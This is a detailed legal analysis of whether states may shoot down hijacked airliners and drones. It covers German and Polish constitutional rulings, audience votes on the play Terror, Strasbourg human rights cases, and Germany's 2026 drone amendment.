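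A pilot who obeyed anyway would be guilty under Section 11 only if he recognised that he was committing a crime, or if this was obvious from the circumstances he knew. A pilot looking at a full airliner could hardly claim that the crime was not obvious. But if the minister's staff wrongly told him that only attackers were on board, and he could not see into the cabin, he might have a defence that the minister lacked. To use their right to refuse, pilots therefore depend on what people on the ground tell them about who is on board.

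After the judgment, Hofmann, a member of the Bundestag, rejected relying on the general right to defend others. According to Humanistische Union's *Auf den Boden der Tatsachen zurückgeholt*, he still wanted a specific law on shooting down aircraft and said that responsibility must not lie with the fighter pilot. Without such a law, much of the responsibility does lie with the pilot, who has to judge within minutes whether an order is lawful. The government took more than a month to give a written answer, in which it declined to say whether such an order would be lawful.

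### What audiences decided in *Terror*

Von Schirach, a criminal lawyer, has the audience act as lay judges and vote on Koch's guilt. In Düsseldorf, spectators voted after the interval by walking through a door marked "guilty" or one marked "not guilty" while staff counted them, the culture site Revierpassagen (2015) reported. The play opened on the same evening in October 2015 in Berlin and Frankfurt, and theatres have since staged it in countries including Austria, Denmark, Hungary, Japan, Poland, Switzerland, Turkey, the United States and Venezuela, according to the Dutch bookseller Donner's description of the book.

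The play's publisher collected the results. Theater Vorpommern (2016) put the total for all productions at that point at 59.4 per cent for acquittal. Von Schirach told The Theatre Times that the vote was almost always 60 to 40 and that the size of the minority had surprised him. After the public broadcaster ARD showed a film of the play on 17 October 2016, 87 per cent of viewers who voted wanted an acquittal, Hefendehl reports.

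The two figures differ by about 27 percentage points, which is a reason not to treat either as a measure of public opinion. Theatregoers had bought tickets for a play about a legal dilemma, while the television result counted only viewers who chose to phone in or vote online. The film may also have been more sympathetic to Koch than the stage productions were, and the figures do not show which of these differences explain the gap.

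Even a perfectly representative audience's vote would not settle the legal question. A spectator who votes "not guilty" may believe that Koch acted lawfully, that he acted unlawfully but should be excused, or that the law requires a conviction but the audience should ignore it. Thommen's teaching slides treat the killing, its justification and its excuse as separate steps, but the ballot combines the last two. Reinhardt (2017) objects that the presiding judge in the television version told viewers to decide what they themselves thought right, which is not how a criminal court reaches a verdict.

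Theater Vorpommern found its 59.4 per cent vote for acquittal worrying because it considered the legal position clear, and it decided to defend the constitution in discussions after the show. The worry may be misplaced, because someone can agree with the Constitutional Court's entire judgment and still acquit Koch, in line with the prevailing view among German scholars.

The broadcast also offered only one guilty verdict, murder with life imprisonment. Thomas Fischer, then a judge at the Federal Court of Justice, called this a populist simplification of the options open to a court. A real court that rejected the excuse could consider manslaughter, which has a minimum sentence of five years and a lower range for less serious cases. Some viewers may have voted to acquit because they thought a life sentence too harsh.

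### An excuse that everyone expects

Critics of the supra-legal excuse can argue that it is a hidden permission. If scholars agree that nobody should go to prison and most of the audience would acquit, a minister can plan to shoot without meeting even the conditions that the 2005 clause imposed. If the officer's account in 2007 was accurate, the air force had already organised its crews around the excuse.

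The excuse is much less reliable than a statute. The minister would face an investigation and probably a trial, and the court might decide that officials cannot use the excuse or that the passengers' deaths were not certain enough. Pilots could refuse the order. The passengers' families could also claim that the state had killed their relatives unlawfully, which they could not do if the shot were justified.

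These differences protect the passengers only if the minister takes the risk of conviction seriously, and Jung's interviews suggest that he did not. A court could deny the excuse to anyone who had announced the decision beforehand and arranged for willing pilots, since that person was following a plan rather than overwhelmed by a sudden conflict. But a minister who made the same plan in secret would then be better off than one who had told the public.

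The present government has dropped Jung's position. In May 2026, two days after the cabinet practised its response to a hijacked aircraft, a deputy government spokesman said that the law was clear and that the government would not have a hijacked airliner shot down. He declined to comment on Jung's statement, the news agency dts reported in *Berlin würde entführtes Passagierflugzeug nicht abschießen* (2026). The announcement does not bind later ministers, but one who gave the order would learn only in court whether the excuse covers members of the government.

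## How do other states and human rights courts draw the line?

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal struck down a rule similar to Germany's on 30 September 2008. It agreed with the German judges that shooting down an airliner full of passengers violates their dignity, and it went further on some points, including what happens in wartime. Other governments have kept the option of shooting, and the United States has done so without a statute. The European Court of Human Rights has judged operations in which state forces killed hostages, but those were sieges on the ground.

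### Poland's clause

The Polish case, decided in Trybunał Konstytucyjny's *Wyrok z dnia 30 września 2008 r* (2008), concerned Article 122a of the Aviation Law, which parliament added in July 2004 on the defence ministry's initiative. The article let the military destroy a civil aircraft if state security required it and the air defence command found that someone was using the aircraft for unlawful acts, "in particular" for a terrorist attack from the air. It referred to Article 18b of the State Border Protection Act for the procedure, under which the minister of defence made the decision.

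Terrorism was therefore only an example, and the Tribunal pointed out that the wording could also cover an aircraft smuggling people or goods, and that "state security" could mean protecting official secrets or infrastructure. Parliament had not intended this. The government's draft covered only terrorist attacks, but the Senate added the phrase about unlawful acts to match the border act. The senators thought this was purely technical, and the lower house, the Sejm, accepted it almost without discussion.

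Some states do shoot at suspected smugglers. Brown describes a programme against drug flights in Colombia and Peru, under which a Peruvian fighter in 2001 fired on a light aircraft carrying American missionaries. A mother and her daughter died.

The Polish defence minister replied that the detailed procedure would prevent such mistakes. A government regulation of December 2004 divided renegade aircraft into "suspected", "probable" and "confirmed", and the minister said that only confirmed ones could be fired on. A foreign civil aircraft was classed as suspected if it met any two of eleven conditions, such as leaving its flight plan, falling silent on the radio or using non-standard phrases. An aircraft whose radio had failed would already meet two if its crew correctly set the transponder code for lost communication. It would then be classed as probable if it kept failing to follow instructions,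 which the crew could not hear. To class it as confirmed, the duty commander needed information showing beyond any doubt that someone meant to use it for an attack.

The last step set a high standard, but the Tribunal found that the three categories had no basis in the statute. The cabinet had written them and could change them. Article 18b also contradicted the minister's assurance that fighters would always intercept and warn an aircraft first, because it allowed immediate destruction when a terrorist attack was suspected.

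The same article contained another power that attracted less attention. If a foreign aircraft kept ignoring instructions after warning shots, the Operational Commander of the Armed Forces could have it destroyed, even without evidence of an attack. The Tribunal thought this power appeared to cover civil aircraft carrying passengers.

### Where the Polish judges differed from the German ones

The First President of the Supreme Court brought the case, so nobody had to show, as the six German complainants did, that the clause threatened them personally. The interior minister, the head of the civil aviation authority and the prosecutor general considered the clause unconstitutional, while the defence minister and the speaker of the Sejm defended it. The five judges were unanimous, according to the court's summary, Trybunał Konstytucyjny's *Wyrok z 30 września 2008 r., K 44/07* (2008).

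The judges held first that the clause was too vague for a law that allowed officials to kill. That was enough to make it void, but like the German Court they also considered whether any such law could be valid. Having found three other violations, they saw no need to decide what the armed forces may do at home, the issue that had made the whole German clause void.

The difference affects aircraft with only attackers on board. In 2006 the German parliament could not have allowed the air force to shoot at one without amending the constitution. The Polish judges said that a clause limited to these aircraft would not raise such serious doubts, because the attackers had chosen to die and would be killed in a fight they had started. The Sejm could probably have passed a precise clause of this kind by ordinary statute, though the undecided point about the armed forces left some risk.

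The Polish judges were also more sceptical about whether a shot could ever come in time. The defence minister told them that fighters would need at least 20 to 25 minutes to intercept an airliner, and that reporting back, deciding and passing on the order would take about five more. In the minister's example, the fighters start from Mińsk Mazowiecki, east of Warsaw, and the airliner flies towards the capital at 800 km/h. The fighters could not stop an airliner coming from the north, east or north-east in time. From other directions, they would reach it 40 to 100 km from the target. At 800 km/h the airliner covers about 67 km in five minutes, so in some of these cases it would reach the target before the fighters received the order.

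The Tribunal concluded from these figures that the clause was in many cases unsuited to its purpose. The German Court had not gone that far, and the Polish finding is closer to Lepsius's view that the German clause was largely symbolic. But the judgment cannot rest on this finding alone, because better radar or more alert bases would weaken it.

On the right to life, the Tribunal allowed the state to limit one person's protection only when that protection could not be reconciled with another person's equal right. It called this a symmetry between what the state sacrifices and what it saves. The judges held that symmetry alone does not permit killing passengers to save people on the ground. They gave the same reasons as the German Court, that a life near its end counts in full and that the state must protect both groups. *Shooting down a renegade type plane and respecting basic human rights*,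 a Polish article on the case, argues that the state may not decide which of its citizens, those on board or those below, will survive.

The judges added three arguments that the German Court had not stressed:

- The danger to people on the ground is always hypothetical to some degree, while a missile means almost certain death for the passengers.
- Passengers who know that the air force may shoot them down might lose the will to fight the hijackers. 
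- The passengers are in danger partly because the state failed to protect them from the hijacking, so it cannot blame the attackers alone for their position.

The first argument is the strongest, since it rests on how alerts develop. The second is a guess about behaviour, and the opposite is just as plausible, because people who expect a missile have good reason to storm the cockpit quickly. The third proves little, because the people in the target are victims of the same failure.

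The Polish ruling goes furthest on war. The German Court limited its judgment to operations outside war, whereas the Constitutional Tribunal noted that Poland's constitution forbids restricting the rights to life and dignity even under martial law. A Polish government therefore could not revive the clause by declaring an emergency. The judges did not explain how this protection applies to civilians who die in a lawful attack on an enemy, so Müller's objection about air strikes is as much a problem for their ruling as for the German one.

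### What the Polish ruling left in place

The judges said that an official might still rely on necessity, or on self-defence if only attackers were on board, a question their German colleagues had left to the criminal courts. Szczepański reads the ruling the same way in *The Constitutional Tribunal and terrorism*. The official would have to judge the particular situation and accept responsibility for the result. The law could then exceptionally spare them punishment for lack of guilt, but it could not declare in advance that killing the passengers was lawful.

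This is close to the German distinction between justification and excuse. A Polish minister may be in a slightly better position, because Polish legislation has rules on necessity, while a German minister would have to rely on an excuse that parliament never enacted.

The ruling struck down Article 122a, but Article 18b, which covered foreign aircraft, remained law because the First President had not challenged it. The text of the law therefore still denied a Lufthansa or Air France flight the protection that a Polish airliner now had. The Tribunal's reasoning rules out this distinction because it gives every passenger in Polish airspace a right to the state's protection. On 28 October 2008 the judges formally alerted the Sejm to the need for legislation on destroying foreign civil aircraft.

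### States that kept the option

When the Tribunal made its comparison in 2008, the United States had no statute like Germany's or Poland's. American legal writers derived the power to shoot down a hijacked airliner from the president's position as commander-in-chief, and most of those who commented on the order of 11 September 2001 approved of it. The Tribunal attributed that order to President Bush, but Vice President Cheney gave it. A statute could at least have settled beforehand whether the vice president may act for the president.

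The Tribunal traced the difference between America and continental Europe to how each describes the threat. American politicians and lawyers spoke of a war on terror, and some theorists concluded that the executive may, or even must, exceed the law's normal limits. Lawyers in continental Europe mostly treated the attacks as a new form of terrorism, not as war. The Tribunal did not decide the case on whether the attacks were called a war, because the Polish constitution recognises a state of emergency only if the authorities formally declare one.

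Russia passed a law on the same subject in 2006, also in response to the September 11 attacks. Brown cites an October 2001 newspaper report that Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, had moved Tornado fighters closer to London to shoot down hijacked airliners. Canada, like the United States, set up procedures for passing shoot-down orders to fighter pilots. Moving fighters or setting up such procedures shows that a government is willing to shoot, but does not give it the legal power to do so.

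The rules whose wording or procedure is public in some detail differ most in the test they set. The American row describes the position on 11 September 2001, and the last row the law in 2008.

| Rule | Who decides | Test | Who stands in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Section 14(3), void since 2006 | Minister of defence | Someone evidently means to use the aircraft to kill people, and nothing else can avert the danger | The minister's deputy in the cabinet |
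| Poland, Article 122a, void since 2008 | Minister of defence | State security requires it, and someone is using the aircraft for unlawful acts | The decision rule names nobody |
| United States, 2001 | President and secretary of defence | No statutory test | The vice president acted, citing the president's approval |
| Poland, Article 18b, foreign aircraft after warning shots | Operational Commander | The aircraft still ignores instructions | The decision rule names nobody |

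The German clause was the most carefully drafted of these and the first to be struck down. A government that relies on general executive power gives a court less text to examine, so a vaguer legal basis may in practice last longer than a precise one.

International air law does not settle the matter either, because Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention leaves states' rights under the UN Charter intact. Major Darren Huskisson, an American military lawyer whom Brown quotes, thinks international law will "clearly excuse" shooting down an airliner being used in a suicide attack. Brown calls the claim astounding and concludes that the law gives no definitive answer. The head of Poland's civil aviation authority likewise told the Tribunal that neither Article 3 bis nor the Charter's article on self-defence resolves the problem.

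The Tribunal lists past cases in which states used force against airliners. Bulgaria shot down an Israeli airliner in 1955, Israel shot down a Libyan one over Sinai in 1973, the Soviet Union shot down a South Korean one in 1983, and an American cruiser shot down an Iranian one in 1988. None of the four aircraft was a renegade, and the last two incidents killed 559 people. The Tribunal observed that in many such cases the supposed threat was a navigational error.

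### What "absolutely necessary" means

The European Convention on Human Rights binds both Poland and Germany, and people can enforce it at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg after trying the national courts. Article 2 protects the right to life. Its second paragraph permits force that causes death only if the force was "absolutely necessary" for one of three purposes: defending a person from unlawful violence, making a lawful arrest or preventing an escape, and lawfully putting down a riot or insurrection. A state that shot at a renegade airliner would rely on the first.

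Many Convention rights allow restrictions that are "necessary in a democratic society", but Article 2 is deliberately more demanding and requires any force to be strictly proportionate to its purpose. The UN's human rights treaty sets a similar limit. Just Security's *Legally Available Options in Response to Russia’s Penetrations of NATO Airspace* (2025) explains that police may use potentially lethal force only when strictly necessary to protect life or prevent serious injury from an imminent threat.

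Article 2 refers to defending "any person" and does not require that the person who dies be the attacker. The Strasbourg court has accepted that a bystander's death in a rescue does not automatically violate it. States may suspend some Convention rights in an emergency, but they may suspend the right to life only for deaths resulting from lawful acts of war. A government could therefore strengthen its case considerably in Strasbourg by showing that a hijacking was an act of war, as it could under German constitutional law.

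### Gibraltar, Moscow and Beslan

In March 1988 British soldiers shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army in Gibraltar. Their superiors had told them that the three had planted a car bomb and could set it off by remote control, but the suspects were unarmed and carried no detonator. In *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995) the Strasbourg court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed, for good reasons, that they had to shoot. But it found, by ten votes to nine, that Britain had violated Article 2. The authorities had let the suspects enter Gibraltar and had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong.

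The judgment assesses the conduct of the person who fires separately from that of the people who prepare the operation. Suppose a fighter pilot shoots down an airliner because controllers on the ground have wrongly told him that hijackers are flying it into a city. The court could accept his belief and still hold the state responsible for building an alert system that treated a radio fault as an attack. Earlier routine loss-of-contact alerts would count against the government because they had shown how often such warnings are false.

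*McCann* also bears on the dispute about intention described earlier. The judges said that the second paragraph of Article 2 mainly describes when the state may use force that can cause an unintended death, rather than when it may kill on purpose. A government would have to argue that it aimed at the aircraft and only foresaw the passengers' deaths, which is a legal form of the double effect argument.

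*Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011) concerned the hostages themselves. In October 2002 armed Chechen separatists held more than 900 people in a Moscow theatre for three days and placed explosives among them. Russian forces pumped a narcotic gas into the building and then stormed it. Most hostages survived, but about 130 died, largely from the effects of the gas.

The court accepted the decision to use the gas. It found that the authorities had good reason to regard a forced end to the siege as the lesser evil, and was willing to judge them less strictly where they had acted under great time pressure and with little control over events. The gas was dangerous, but it left the hostages a high chance of survival if the rescue went well. The court still found that Russia had violated Article 2, because the evacuation was slow and doctors lacked information and coordination. Russia also failed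 to investigate properly.

*Tagayeva and Others v. Russia* (2017) concerned the siege of a school in Beslan in September 2004, where attackers held more than 1,100 people, most of them children and their relatives. After explosions in the gymnasium on the third day, security forces fired tank guns, grenade launchers and thermobaric weapons at the building while hostages were still inside. More than 330 people died in the siege. The European Court of Human Rights did not deny that the forces could use lethal force at that point, but held that such indiscriminate weapons were not absolutely necessary. It also criticised Russian law for failing to set clear rules on the use of force in such operations.

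### Could near-certain death pass the test?

None of these judgments concerns an aircraft, and in 2008 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal noted that the European Court of Human Rights had not yet ruled on taking one innocent life to save another. The German and Polish rulings dealt with statutes that nobody had used, so neither concerned an actual shootdown.

A government defending a shot would start from *Finogenov*. The Strasbourg judges accepted that the state may knowingly put hostages in mortal danger to prevent a greater loss of life. They also showed understanding for officials who have very little time, and a defence minister would have minutes where the Russian authorities had days. If the aircraft was about to hit a crowded building and every other measure had failed, the government could argue that the shot was "absolutely necessary" in the plainest sense, and that the passengers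 lost only the short time left before the crash. Unlike the German guarantee of dignity, the text of Article 2 does not forbid this conclusion outright.

The families of the passengers would answer that the gas was acceptable because most hostages could expect to survive it. A missile that breaks up an airliner leaves the passengers practically no chance. That is closer to the tank fire at Beslan than to the gas in Moscow, and worse than Beslan, where some hostages could still escape. The Moscow operation was also meant to save the same people it endangered, and with explosives in the hall, each of them may have been safer with the gas than without it. Shooting down an airliner kills the passengers solely for the benefit of others.

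The families have the better argument on the existing cases. *Finogenov* shows that the state may risk hostages' lives to rescue them, but that reasoning does not extend easily to killing all of them. The Tribunal expected the same result in 2008, citing academic work predicting that a clause like the German one would fail in Strasbourg. Still, the Strasbourg court normally judges what a state did in a particular case and avoids general rules where it can. If the facts were as clear as in the government's version, some judges might hesitate to find the shootdown a violation.

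The European Court of Human Rights might not have to decide whether a state may shoot down a hijacked airliner. Under *McCann* and *Tagayeva*, it can find a violation in the planning of the operation or the law behind it without ruling on the final shot. This puts a government that secretly intends to shoot in a difficult position, because the court expects the rules on lethal force to be clear and published, but the German and Polish courts have held that no statute may authorise killing the passengers. A minister in either country who ordered a shootdown and then relied on necessity would have no such rules to cite.

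If the government did not shoot, relatives of people killed on the ground could also bring a case in Strasbourg. In *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998) the court held that authorities must take reasonable steps within their powers when they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to someone's life. It found that Russia had breached this duty in the Beslan case, because officials had received warnings of an attack in the area and had done too little. A shot that the constitution forbids is hardly within a minister's powers, so the relatives would have more success with complaints about poor airport security, an ignored warning or a building that nobody tried to evacuate.

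## Why may the German armed forces now shoot down drones but not airliners?

Since 2026 the Aviation Security Act has allowed the German armed forces to shoot at an uncrewed aircraft to prevent a catastrophe. No German statute allows them to shoot at an airliner full of passengers. The difference goes back to the Federal Constitutional Court's 2006 judgment, which rested on both the limits on using military weapons at home and human dignity. In 2012 the court gave up most of its objection to using military weapons at home, but it did not change its ruling on human dignity. Shooting at a drone with nobody on board does not violate anyone's dignity, so from then on parliament could permit it without amending the constitution, although it took more than thirteen years to do so.

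### How the Court reopened the question of weapons

Bavaria and Hesse had brought their own case against the Act, which went to the Court's Second Senate, while the 2006 judgment had come from the First. If one senate wants to depart from a legal view on which the other has based a decision, both must decide the question together as the Plenary. In 2010 the Second Senate asked whether the First still held that soldiers could never use military weapons in disaster relief. The First Senate said it did, so the question went to the Plenary.

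In its decision of 3 July, the Plenary of the Federal Constitutional Court (2012) held that Article 35, the constitution's rule on disasters and especially grave accidents, does not generally exclude military weapons. The First Senate had reasoned that soldiers who support the police may use only equipment that the police have. The Plenary replied that the article specifies whom soldiers support but not what equipment they may use. Article 87a(4), which deals with armed uprisings, also lets the government deploy soldiers "to support" the police, and lawyers accept that these soldiers may use military weapons against insurgents who have them. Parliament developed both rules from a single draft clause in 1968, so the same words probably have the same meaning.

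The First Senate had also relied on the history of Article 35, but the Plenary found the records contradictory. At a parliamentary hearing in 1967, the interior ministers of Schleswig-Holstein and Hamburg said the armed forces were there to supply equipment the police lacked. But when discussing internal unrest, both also said soldiers should use police equipment. The judges concluded that parliament had no definite intention. Parliament had been thinking mainly of the 1962 flood, but the judges did not think this excluded dangers nobody had imagined at the time.

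The Plenary attached strict conditions to any use of the armed forces under Article 35, and above all to the use of military weapons:

- The event must be on a catastrophic scale. It is not enough that a Land's police cannot cope, and the judges expressly excluded dangers arising from a demonstrating crowd.
- The accident must already be under way, and catastrophic harm must be likely to follow soon unless someone intervenes.
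- Both the deployment and the choice of weapon must be a last resort.
- The government may not use Article 35 to get round the stricter rules on armed uprisings.

With the weapons objection largely gone, parliament could pass a narrower clause for aircraft with only attackers or nobody on board.

### Justice Gaier's dissent

One judge, Justice Gaier, dissented on the question of weapons and accused the Plenary of amending the constitution under the name of interpretation. After the 2006 judgment, the federal government had proposed an amendment to let the armed forces use military means in especially grave accidents, but it could not get the necessary majority even as a grand coalition. In Gaier's view, the Court was now giving the government a power that parliament had refused it.

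Gaier also read the records differently from the majority. In 1968 the Bundestag's legal affairs committee had proposed allowing armed deployments only against insurgents with military weapons. The majority thought this proposal might apply only to uprisings, because it appeared under the heading "Domestic Emergency". Gaier pointed out that the government's draft had also used that term for disasters.

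Gaier's best argument concerned time. When a disaster threatens more than one Land, Article 35(3) gives the decision to the whole cabinet. A cabinet can meet while a river is rising, but a danger that only military weapons can stop usually leaves only minutes. Gaier inferred that parliament cannot have meant to allow such weapons if it gave the decision to such a slow body. The argument is persuasive for dangers that cross Land boundaries but weaker for a disaster within one Land, because Article 35(2) doesn't say who must decide for the federation, and parliament used that gap in 2026.

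Gaier thought the Plenary's conditions were too vague to restrain a government. He imagined officials sending in armed soldiers by citing the mere fear of violence at a protest, such as the one against the 2007 G8 summit in Heiligendamm. He doubted that the judges' remark about crowds would stop them. He also saw little gain in security to offset this risk. Fighter jets could threaten a renegade airliner and fire warning shots, but they could not lawfully fire at it. A new statute could permit force only against unmanned aircraft or aircraft carrying no one but the attackers. Parliament has since passed a rule for unmanned aircraft, but not one for aircraft with only attackers on board.

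### Why the defence minister cannot replace the cabinet

The Plenary, with Gaier agreeing, also confirmed that only the whole Federal Government may deploy the armed forces when a disaster threatens several Länder. The constitution defines the Federal Government as the chancellor and the ministers together. Some other articles, such as the one on home searches, name a substitute for urgent cases, but Article 35(3) does not. The judges concluded that the cabinet cannot hand this power to one of its members and that parliament cannot reassign it by statute. They rejected exceptions based on the defence minister's command of the armed forces, the state's duty to protect life or an unwritten emergency power.

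The Second Senate then decided the case brought by Bavaria and Hesse on 20 March 2013. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Application for judicial review submitted by Bavaria and Hesse* (2013), a press release on the order, the Senate struck down the two sentences of Section 13(3) that let the defence minister decide in urgent cases. Because the order requires a particular group of people to decide, it also bears on whether a machine could. The Senate upheld the other provisions on the armed forces. Fighters may therefore force an aircraft off course or fire warning shots with their on-board weapons, which removes the inconsistency left by the 2006 judgment.

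The Senate upheld Section 15, on checking, warning and diverting aircraft, but read it narrowly as covering only technical help, such as guiding a pilot who is ill or lost. Once the authorities establish that someone means to use the aircraft as a weapon, a fighter flying alongside counts as a threat, and the armed forces need a formal deployment decision.

A renegade airliner will usually endanger several Länder, so the cabinet must meet before a fighter may fire even a warning shot. Gaier thought it would hardly ever manage this in time because German airspace is small. The requirement probably explains why the whole cabinet, not just the defence minister, took part in a hijacking exercise in May 2026.

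### What parliament allowed in 2026

After 2013 the constitution no longer prevented the armed forces from shooting down an empty aircraft, but no statute authorised them to do so. The federal government's bill to fill this gap, the *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2025), refers to a marked rise in reports of illegal drones over critical infrastructure since Russia attacked Ukraine. Some of these drones perform so well that the government thinks foreign states may be behind them. Under the law then in force, soldiers helping a federal state could fire a warning shot or force a drone to land, but they could not fire at the drone itself.

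The new Section 15a(2) lets the armed forces use armed force or "other means", such as jammers that disrupt a drone's radio links, against unmanned aircraft (*unbemannte Luftfahrzeuge*) to prevent an especially grave accident. Commanders must still choose the measure likely to do the least harm, so they should not shoot at a drone over a crowd if a jammer can bring it down safely.

According to the German government's explanatory memorandum, soldiers may use force only if the circumstances indicate that someone intends to use the drone against people's lives or a critical installation, and if force is the only way to avert the danger. The void Section 14(3) set out a similar test in the statute itself, but covered only attacks on people's lives. Although the 2026 test appears only in the memorandum, courts would probably apply much of it anyway, because the Second Senate held in 2013 that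 the term "especially grave accident" incorporates all the constitutional limits.

The memorandum's examples include an attack on a large crowd, a drone carrying explosives or chemical, biological or radioactive material, and attacks on liquefied natural gas terminals or dangerous industrial plants. It also states that Section 15(1) does not apply, so soldiers don't have to check, warn or divert the drone before they fire. This makes sense for an unmanned drone, because the person steering it may be far away and unable to see a fighter's signals. If the soldiers are wrong about the purpose of a drone with nobody on board, they destroy someone's property, though falling wreckage can injure people.

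The amendment also speeds up the decision when only one Land is in danger. Previously, the defence minister made it and had to consult the interior minister. Under the new Section 13(2), the Ministry of Defence decides and only has to inform the interior ministry without delay. The memorandum says the Ministry of Defence can delegate the decision internally, and notes that the constitution does not prescribe who must take it in a regional case.

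If several Länder are in danger, the cabinet must still decide. The quicker procedure therefore suits a drone launched a short distance from its target. It is less suited to a series of near-simultaneous drone attacks in different places, another of the memorandum's examples, because those places could easily be in different Länder.

The table shows how the rules now differ. It leaves out the armed forces' separate right to protect their own bases.

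| Situation | Who decides or acts | What the armed forces may do |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign state's military drone enters German airspace | The armed forces, as a matter of defence | Shoot it down |
| An illegal drone causes a danger short of a catastrophe | The police | Lend equipment and technical help |
| A drone threatens a catastrophe in one Land | The Ministry of Defence, at the Land's request | Use weapons or jammers |
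| A drone threatens a catastrophe in several Länder | The whole cabinet | Use weapons or jammers |
| A renegade airliner with passengers threatens several Länder | The whole cabinet | Force it off course or to land, threaten force, fire warning shots |

Parliament could now authorise the armed forces to shoot down a light aircraft with no one but the attacker on board, but Section 15a covers only unmanned aircraft. If someone repeated the Frankfurt motor glider flight of 2003, the air force could threaten the pilot and fire warning shots, but the Act would still not authorise it to shoot him down.

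### Who is responsible for a drone?

The Bundestag's interior committee heard six experts on the bill on 26 January 2026. The transcript, *Wortprotokoll der 22. Sitzung* (2026), shows that the experts disagreed about whether the armed forces should have this job at all, and that several doubted the forces would do it often.

Simon Gauseweg of the European University Viadrina welcomed the power to shoot in principle but expected it to have little practical effect. He said that an especially grave accident must be comparable in its effects to a civil war or a military attack. He had in mind drone attacks on nuclear power stations or dams, and perhaps on gas terminals, but not on critical infrastructure in general. On this view, most of the drone sightings that prompted the bill remain police matters. He concluded that the armed forces' new role was either symbolic politics or a worrying blurring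 of the line between police and military tasks.

A member of the Left party asked Gauseweg whether moving the decision from the minister to the ministry removed a safeguard. He did not think it significantly weakened protection. The minister remains in command and can reserve the decision for himself, while a standing chain of command can react at night without waking him. Gauseweg was more concerned that the interior ministry, which is closer to the police, no longer has a say.

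Arnd Krummen of the police union GdP called drone defence a police task and feared that officials would summon the armed forces as soon as a drone might be carrying explosives. He wanted soldiers to provide only technical help. Heiko Stotz of the soldiers' association welcomed the shorter chain of command but warned that soldiers could not permanently guard civilian sites. He said neither the armed forces nor the police had enough equipment to stop drones across the country.

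Even detecting the drones is difficult. Ralph Beisel of the airports association said that the federal police were installing systems that would detect 90 to 95 per cent of drones at eight large airports. Gerald Wissel, who represents commercial drone operators, doubted that figure. He also asked who would tell dangerous drones from harmless ones, since an observer on the ground cannot tell whether a drone is flying legally. He expects about 10,000 commercial drone flights a day in ten years.

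The objections did not change the bill. According to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026), the governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats voted for it in committee, as did the AfD, while the Greens and the Left voted against. The Left argued that Section 15a(2) exceeded the constitution's limits, and that shooting down a drone carrying chemical or radioactive material would not avert the danger. The second argument is a good one for some cargoes, because a shot could spread them, but it does not apply to a drone carrying a bomb towards a crowd if soldiers can bring it down over open ground.

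The Greens complained instead that the interior ministry could have taken charge of drone defence but had treated it as partly the job of the armed forces and partly that of the Länder, so that everyone could blame someone else if something went wrong. The committee also backed a resolution asking the government to examine whether operators of critical infrastructure should be allowed to detect and repel drones themselves, which would add private companies to the bodies involved in drone defence.

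Parliament passed the bill unchanged on 26 February 2026, and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the Länder, had until 20 March to respond, according to the Bundestag's *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2026). The amendment was to take effect the day after its promulgation. The Bundeswehr's web page *Drohnenabwehr*, dated 9 June 2026, treats the gaps in the Aviation Security Act as already closed.

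The argument over who is responsible for drone defence continued. On 18 August 2026 the interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, opened a drone research centre at Cochstedt, near Magdeburg, and called it a highlight of Germany's security architecture. Eikmanns (2026), in the newspaper report *Abwehr von Drohnen*, thought the state of the country's drone defences gave more reason for humility than for pride, and the headline described the division of responsibilities as still chaotic.

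The criticism seems fair. Whether the police or the armed forces should deal with a drone depends on who sent it, what it is carrying and how much damage it could do, and usually nobody knows this in the first minutes. The authorities face much the same problem with an airliner that doesn't answer the radio, but they have far less time to find out when a drone is launched from a nearby field.

### The same line in Japan and Lithuania

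Japan has also made it easier to shoot at uncrewed aircraft while keeping stricter rules for those with people on board. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the government relaxed the rules for its Self-Defense Forces. Until then, pilots intercepting an intruder in Japanese airspace could fire only in self-defence or a similar emergency, which an uncrewed balloon would rarely cause. They may now also fire at uncrewed balloons and aircraft to protect people and property on the ground or the safety of other flights.

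After drones entered Lithuania from Belarus, its parliament went further in September 2025 and allowed the army to shoot down any drone that violates the country's airspace, without having to establish that it is a threat. Germany's requirement of a looming catastrophe looks much stricter. The difference is smaller for foreign military drones, because the German armed forces can treat their intrusion as a matter of defence and do not need Section 15a.

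### No pilot, or nobody on board?

All these rules assume that an aircraft without a pilot has no one on board. This is almost always true of the drones that worry governments today, but the assumption will be less reliable once pilotless air taxis carry passengers.

Section 15a does not define *unbemannt*, and the memorandum uses "drones" as another word for unmanned aircraft. Under Regulation 2018/1139, the EU's basic law on civil aviation, an aircraft is unmanned if it flies autonomously or by remote control without a pilot on board, so it can be unmanned even with passengers on board. Implementing Regulation 2019/947, which governs drone flights, provides for flights that carry people and puts them in its most strictly regulated category.

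Suppose someone takes control of a pilotless air taxi carrying two passengers over Munich and steers it towards a full stadium. Under the EU definition, the taxi is an unmanned aircraft. If German courts used the same definition for Section 15a, an officer with authority delegated by the Ministry of Defence could order it shot down without warning. The amendment would then allow the armed forces to kill the two passengers, even though the 2006 judgment forbids shooting down a full airliner.

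The 2006 judgment would still protect people in a hijacked air taxi, because its reasoning does not depend on how many passengers there are or whether there is a pilot. They are, if anything, more helpless than people in an airliner, because they have no crew to help them and no cockpit to storm. Gaier likewise contrasted unmanned aircraft with those with passengers and crew on board, and said that parliament could not permit shooting down the latter.

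A court would therefore have to decide whether to read Section 15a narrowly or to strike down part of it. German judges prefer a reading that keeps a statute constitutional, and the Second Senate adopted one for Section 15 in 2013. They refused to do this for Section 14(3) in 2006, but Section 15a is easier to read narrowly. An ordinary German speaker might well say that an aircraft with people inside is not *unbemannt*, and all the examples in the memorandum concern drones used as weapons or to carry dangerous material. So the courts would probably exclude occupied air taxis from the clause.

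That would not help the two passengers if the officer had read the clause differently. He would have very little time, and the section would not require him to try a warning first. A warning would also be of little use to passengers who cannot steer or land the taxi. Parliament could remove the doubt about the law by limiting Section 15a to aircraft with nobody on board.

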